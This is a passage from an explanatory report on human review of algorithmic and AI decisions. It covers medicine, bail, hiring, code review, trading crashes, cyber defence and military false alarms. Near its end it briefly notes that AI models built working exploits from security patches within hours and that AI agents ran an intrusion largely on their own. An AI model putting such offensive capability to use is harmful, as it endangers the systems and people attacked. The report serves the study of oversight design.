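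Larger reviews have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI helped clinicians, but that the two together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than one after the other. This is in some tension with the advice to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, a practice that reduced deference to the AI in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

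AI does not reliably save doctors time either. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out four minutes saved or five minutes lost. AI does speed up some tasks. In a randomised test described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, people with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as a manual search of the records and in much less time.

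Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued from such evidence that once AI is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs a health AI company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. The averages support their argument where a doctor reviews every case. They are much weaker evidence about a doctor who sees only the cases where the AI is unsure, which was the best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment.

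In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an answer with citations to medical sources from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

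The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right, so adding them lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. They were about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but at CORA's error rate, the c/f test requires a ratio above seven for physicians to improve accuracy.

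Exam questions favour AI, though, because CORA had a list of options to choose from and its language model may have been trained on some of these public questions. The Llama 4 version of CORA scored only 62.2% on open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports, where a person might have had more to add. No physicians answered those questions.

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone when they make different mistakes. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than either one's alone. Campagner and colleagues found that a pair could do better than either member despite some automation bias, as long as the two members' errors were unrelated enough.

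In the largest trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Swedish breast cancer screening to either ordinary screening by two radiologists or screening with AI support. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could have been chance. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

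The mammography trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologists contributed. But it is strong evidence, from real patients, that a health service can substantially cut human review and catch more disease if it concentrates reviewers on the riskiest cases.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how much harm deliberate errors in AI advice do. In the trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of them received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted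 the AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, tested a remedy. Half the physicians saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested the average and the case-by-case ratings together, so their separate effects are unknown. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than a model's natural errors, which they may share.

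*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were far more vulnerable. The 27 participants rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

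By contrast, Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only about 7% of cases, close to the 6–11% in earlier medical studies. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. The AI still improved their performance overall.

### How people can rely on AI both too much and too little

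Some of these differences come from which decisions researchers count. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, which is about 2% of all their decisions but 35% of those in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Automation bias can therefore be rare overall even if people often defer to the AI when it is wrong.

The same physicians also relied on CORA too little. When they were wrong and it was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time. They were almost equally likely to defer to CORA when they were right and it was wrong. But they missed 61 right answers by sticking with their own wrong ones and only 17 by deferring, because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. If the researchers had planted errors so that CORA was usually wrong when it disagreed, the same behaviour would have looked like excessive trust.

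The results in each case depend on whether the person has information that separates the machine's good answers from its bad ones. Fact-checkers could search the web, and they added most where GPT-4o was unsure. Experienced radiologists can see more in a mammogram than novices can, and they were better at resisting wrong suggestions. CORA's citations were a less reliable guide. Physicians abandoned their own right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no such citation. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations generously.

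How much deference to AI lowers accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so a 60-point drop in inexperienced readers' accuracy on those cases lowered their accuracy across the 40 mammograms by about 18 points. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and readers behaved the same way, the loss would be about one point, and even a modest benefit from the correct suggestions would outweigh it. Readers might well check less carefully if errors were that rare, but even if they missed every error, the loss could not exceed two points.

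## Workplace and court records of human review

In experiments, researchers know which answers are right. Court and company records show how professionals behave when the stakes are real, but they lack many of the outcomes needed to judge the decisions. If a judge jails a defendant until trial against an algorithm's advice, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up in court. If a manager rejects an applicant whom a test rated highly, nobody learns how long the applicant would have stayed in the job.

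### Filling in the missing outcomes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem in a study of bail judges in a large US city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention, and the judge can override the recommendation for any reason.

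A judge may override the algorithm because of a general preference for releasing more or fewer people, or because of a different view of who is dangerous. Only the second tests the judge's skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, lowest scores first

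A positive number means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. The second rate can't be fully observed, because the judge jailed some people whom the algorithm would have released. But the court's shift system assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 14%. Extending this trend suggests a rate of about 16% if all low-scoring defendants were released. Repeating this at different score cutoffs gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

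The method depends on that line being roughly right. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far. Without random assignment, the same records would be almost useless, because anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

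The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

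The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest and had similar experience and political affiliations, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

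The court averaged only about 600 cases per judge, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably. Teaching all judges which extra facts are worth considering would therefore be safer than letting only the best tenth overrule the algorithm.

The main objection is that judges may have aims the algorithm ignores. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. But a judge who is good at predicting misconduct might still fall short of the legal standard by, for example, releasing a mother to look after her children.

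The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims. A judge might give a young burglar a short sentence because young people are less culpable, even though they are more likely to reoffend. This decision would look like a mistake if it were judged only against an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. Angelova and colleagues therefore consider the value of human discretion difficult to measure in sentencing.

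Judges may also defer to algorithms to protect their careers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra deference that public scrutiny produced did not noticeably improve their decisions.

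The economist Albright studied a period in Kentucky when judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. As *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains, decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions of risk had not, so the judges were responding to more than new information. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Giving judges more time would do little to reduce this kind of deference.

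The influence of a recommendation can also fade. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and Megan Stevenson found that judges there gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky and Virginia, which had both adopted such tools to jail fewer people. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, they found that many judges ignored the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a recommendation may sway judges in close cases but have little effect on the system overall. A study of only the first months after a reform could easily overestimate its effect.

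### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test whose algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker spent the first weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. Workers hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

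Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires with the test available. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the maximum the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies, and it averaged 22%.

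Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 6–7% shorter stays, even among managers at the same site with similar pools of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired a month or more later, which gives some evidence of how long passed-over applicants would have stayed in the job. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

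Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about 62,000 workers and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The most obvious other aim, accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, therefore doesn't seem to explain the exceptions. Managers could still have valued something that neither length of stay nor hourly output captures.

This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. The records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such cases should be less common. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from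 their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Code review under a doubled workload

These judges and managers lost accuracy because they trusted themselves too much, and delay had little to do with it. In software, the problem is the volume of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target to use AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main program. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

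The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, and the company changed how it checked code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
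| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Before the target, about 11% of pull requests went in without any human review. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and about 32% had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts this pattern for overloaded reviewers. To comment on the same share of code as before, people would have had to comment on nearly twice as much as they did.

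After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company accepted 91% of all pull requests before and 85% afterwards.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that the lost reviews were useless, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reversed. Other firms may not be able to double their output this way, because this company gave its developers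 unlimited AI tools and had many new code collections, where the gains were largest.

Light review is common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for work done without AI. Newcomers' code would seem to need review most, though small projects may have nobody else to do it.

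AI authorship may not fully explain the decline in human code review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the rate of human review was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half since early 2024, and the rate for code without traces of AI fell to match the rate for code with them. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over more code, whether or not AI helped write it.

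### How much of the lost output does review explain?

AI has increased the amount of code people write far more than the amount of software they publish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub to match developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved up to 180% more commits (sets of code changes) but published only 30% more releases (the numbered versions that users install). Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages of software production.

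Their detailed results suggest that review by colleagues is only part of it:

| Increase after adopting | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 109% | 65% | 20% |

With autocomplete, almost all of the drop from commits to releases comes before anyone opens a pull request, which is when a colleague would normally review the code. With agents, commits rise to 2.1 times their old level, pull requests to 1.65 times and releases to 1.2 times, so in proportional terms about two-fifths of the drop comes before the pull request. Formal review can therefore explain at most three-fifths of the drop, and part of that comes from testing, integration and decisions about when to publish.

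This is probably only a rough limit. Developers also check an agent's code themselves before submitting it, and they may submit less if they expect a long wait. Counting releases could also understate the gain, because each release may now contain more new features.

Weak demand may also matter. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users just haven't found them. Faster code review would not increase demand in either case. A company that doubled its reviewers could expect to recover some of the missing releases, but probably not most of them.

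### Untested hypotheses and unread papers

Some scientists report a similar backlog. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

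A backlog of hypotheses is not necessarily a loss. If AI suggests ten ideas and a laboratory has time to test the best two, science may advance faster than if the laboratory had only two ideas. More reviewers would not clear the whole backlog, because experiments also need equipment, materials and time. The figures also come from scientists' own impressions.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, is a clearer case of limited human attention. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. From 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. This did not limit the number of submitters, and Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose that month, to a record 42,152.

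STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to make submitting papers more demanding for its 2027 edition. According to its programme committee's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The public list still reached 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

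The video requirement shifts some of the work of review to authors, who are best placed to do it. Authors who can't explain a proof will struggle to record a convincing video, and a reviewer may notice this sooner than an error deep in a long proof. But a clear explanation does not make a proof correct, and an AI can help write the script.

### Letting a program check the proof

Automating the checking as well might clear much of this backlog. AI reviewers already read most of the code at He and colleagues' company, but they can miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it. A proof checker is more dependable. An author states exactly what the software must do and supplies a proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The checker rejects invalid steps whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

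Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. This is strong evidence against the idea that careful checking must always take scarce experts a long time. Nobody has to search the code by hand for the faults that the proofs exclude.

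People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A function that returns an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. In real software the list of requirements can be long, and an AI that drafts it may leave out the same thing it left out of the code. If a reviewer approves the requirements without reading them, the automation bias is still there, just at an earlier stage.

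People also have to check the limits of a proof. One of the project's results shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. The result covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. Somebody has to judge whether the library's real users stay within those limits and, unless the proof also covers this, whether a bug fix has changed a behaviour that other software relies on.

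Machine-checked proofs could save reviewers a lot of routine work in software and mathematics. A conference could ask for one with every submission and have its reviewers spend their time on whether the theorem is new and worth knowing. Proofs would help much less in a laboratory, where a hypothesis about a drug still needs an experiment, and they couldn't establish whether a particular defendant in a bail hearing will come back to court.

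## Financial markets and cyber defence, where machines act before people can

A trading firm can't hold each order for a person to approve, because prices change within milliseconds. Similarly, an automated attack can spread through a network before anyone has read the alert. In both fields, people therefore set limits in advance, let machines enforce them and step in afterwards.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

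*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC), reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about Europe, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

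The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, so this reselling made it sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

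The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at CME, the futures exchange, stopped trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and prices steadied and then began to recover. CME Group later testified that shares, which had no such rule, kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. CME had an interest in praising its rule, but the timing supports its account.

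The large order does not fully explain the crash. The program sold only about 35,000 contracts before the low point and sold the rest while prices were rising. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

Many trading firms' systems also paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to resume. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but whereas CME's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some of those orders met only placeholder bids of a penny, which dealers had posted without expecting to trade. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel these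 trades.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later a fault at Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, ran for much longer because no automatic limit stopped it. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installing new software in July 2012 missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had switched it on. Knight had also moved the code that signalled to the function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function.

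On 1 August the server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff were on the loop throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looking for the cause then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

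The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed it in less than a second. Faster or more attentive staff could have reduced the loss, but only an automatic stop could have kept it small.

Human review at an earlier stage could still have prevented the incident. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. This check would have slightly delayed the release of new software without slowing trading.

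### What a pause does

The United States had had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, since 1988. They did not trigger in the flash crash because the first level required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that level applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash came later. Regulators later tightened these rules and approved price bands for individual shares.

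Under the current rules, a computer compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close every second. A fall of 7% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it again. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. During a 15-minute halt, traders can cancel old orders, submit new ones and check whether the news that moved prices is true. Trading in each share then restarts with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

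The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that prices became calmer after the halts and that every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But exchanges and trading firms wrote this assessment of their own rules. They also had no equally bad days without a halt for comparison, so prices might have calmed down anyway.

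CME staff still had to stop the related futures by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may create a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it. A state that expects an attack may strike first for a similar reason. In October 1997, the US market reopened after its first halt and fell to the next threshold within 24 minutes. A committee advising the SEC also cited evidence from China that selling intensified as prices neared a 7% threshold.

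The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% threshold, which modestly supports this finding. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so a rush to sell had little time to develop. The thresholds in 1997 and in China also closed the market for the rest of the day, which gives people a much stronger reason to sell early than a 15-minute pause does. The evidence therefore favours short pauses with widely spaced thresholds, though it comes from only a few days of trading.

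### How quickly attackers move and defenders repair

A software maker that discovers a security flaw usually discloses it and releases a patch, meaning a correction that users must install. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Researchers measure both sides of this race:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
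| Median time for an organisation to patch a flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Share of flaws on the US government's "known exploited" list that organisations had fully fixed | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) |

The latest attack time comes from the security firm Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The average is negative because attackers often use a flaw before a patch exists. The 2018 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The repair figures come from a Verizon study of about 13,000 organisations, reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That article notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

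Another tracker, the Zero Day Clock, shows the average time from disclosure to attack falling from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) points out that the tracker counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google data showing that monthly disclosures doubled to 10,740 between January and August 2026, but that attackers had used only 0.23% of the year's flaws. At that rate, about 25 of August's flaws would need urgent attention, though the share could rise as attackers get to the newer ones.

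AI has made the first attacks much faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and the model produced a working attack within an hour of one patch appearing in the public code. The corrected browser reached users 18 days later. In a real campaign against the printing software PaperCut, an attacker went from setting up a workspace to breaking into the first victim in under four hours. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* says investigators eventually found at least 395 affected organisations in 48 countries, though the attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of those identified.

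People can't patch every flaw at this speed, so they have to choose which to fix first. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria, including whether attackers are already using them and whether the affected system is open to the internet. Agencies have three days to fix any flaw that meets all four. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into this group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline, and expects it to apply often. Three days would also have been too slow once the PaperCut attack had begun.

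### Automatic blocking and its mistakes

The case for letting machines respond is strongest after an attacker has got in. In September 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure by themselves. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). Faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a human review step can guarantee defeat against an attacker who has automated every decision.

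This argument applies more to containing an attack than to repairing software. The 43 days that organisations take to patch a flaw include testing, scheduling and work on other flaws, so removing a ten-minute approval would barely shorten the process. Kutscher also found that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

A temporary block can protect a system while people prepare the repair. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, E the extra damage an attack would do while waiting for a person, and B the cost of blocking legitimate activity. If the person would always judge correctly, an automatic block is better than waiting when

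pE > (1 − p)B

Suppose waiting for a person to decide would add $100,000 of damage if an attack is real. If wrongly disconnecting an office laptop costs $100, the machine should disconnect it whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. If wrongly shutting down a hospital's network costs $1 million, the chance has to be above about 91%.

Mistaken blocks by automated defences can spread as quickly as attacks. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantined it, which left computers around the world restarting repeatedly or cut off from their networks. A rule that wrongly blocks only one login in 1,000 would still lock out up to 1,000 people for every million logins. Attackers who learn the rule can also fake an attack to make a company block its own customers.

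The remedy is to limit what the machine may do. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* recommends narrow, temporary measures, such as disabling the affected feature, and agreeing on the authority to use them before an emergency. Staff then check that the block stops the attack and that legitimate users can still work. People still make the slower decision about the permanent repair.

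### Where the comparison with war fails

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the flash crash as a warning about automated nuclear systems. They note that the market recovered after losing around a trillion dollars in value within minutes, while nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon. No government can recall a launched ballistic missile the way exchanges cancelled the worst trades on the evening of the crash.

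The SEC and CFTC can also halt or suspend trading for everyone, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. A trader loses little by stopping when all the others must stop too. No authority can force two hostile states to pause together, and if one pauses alone, the other can use the time to attack. The trading firms that paused separately in 2010 could wait safely outside the market, but a threatened state can't withdraw from a confrontation in the same way.

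Financial losses also have limits. Knight nearly went bankrupt, and its parent merged with another trading company the following year, but the market kept working. An accidental attack, however, can provoke retaliation that does far more damage than the original mistake.

Only some mistakes in cyber defence can be undone. A company can lift a mistaken block within minutes, but it can't make stolen data secret again, and no regulator can order the attackers to pause.

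Armed forces can still adopt the market safeguards that don't require an enemy's agreement. A navy could cap how many missiles an automatic defence system can fire before a person must reauthorise it, just as Knight could have capped its own positions. Choosing the cap would be harder, though, because a ship whose defences reach it during a real attack could sink, whereas an unnecessary trading halt delays traders by a few minutes.

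## Military accidents and near misses

Armed forces rarely publish records of their ordinary decisions, so most of what outsiders know about human reviewers in war comes from accidents and near misses. In those cases, investigators or journalists worked out what the machine reported and how people responded.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. New satellites designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles had instead picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

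Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. In interviews many years later, he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that the ground radars had seen nothing, and that he did not trust the new system. The small number of missiles was probably his best reason. A ground radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first few minutes proved little. Petrov also admitted that he had been far from certain, and put the odds of a real attack at about even.

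A land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so every minute Petrov spent thinking left his leaders less time to respond. But if the attack had been real, radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later. His doubt risked a delay, but reporting the alarm as real could have led them to launch in response to a false alarm.

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. But by Petrov's own account, he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, so his superiors knew about the alarm and could have questioned his judgment.

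Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. Under the procedures that Podvig describes, they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, so Petrov may not have saved the world, as people sometimes say he did. But tensions were high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Petrov believed that nobody would have contradicted him if he had confirmed the alarm. He prevented a dangerous mistake at the first stage of a process with further checks, and it is impossible to say how likely those checks were to fail.

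Petrov also thought his colleagues would have reported an attack. They were career soldiers trained to follow orders, and he had a civilian education. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who happened to be on duty that night.

### The Vincennes
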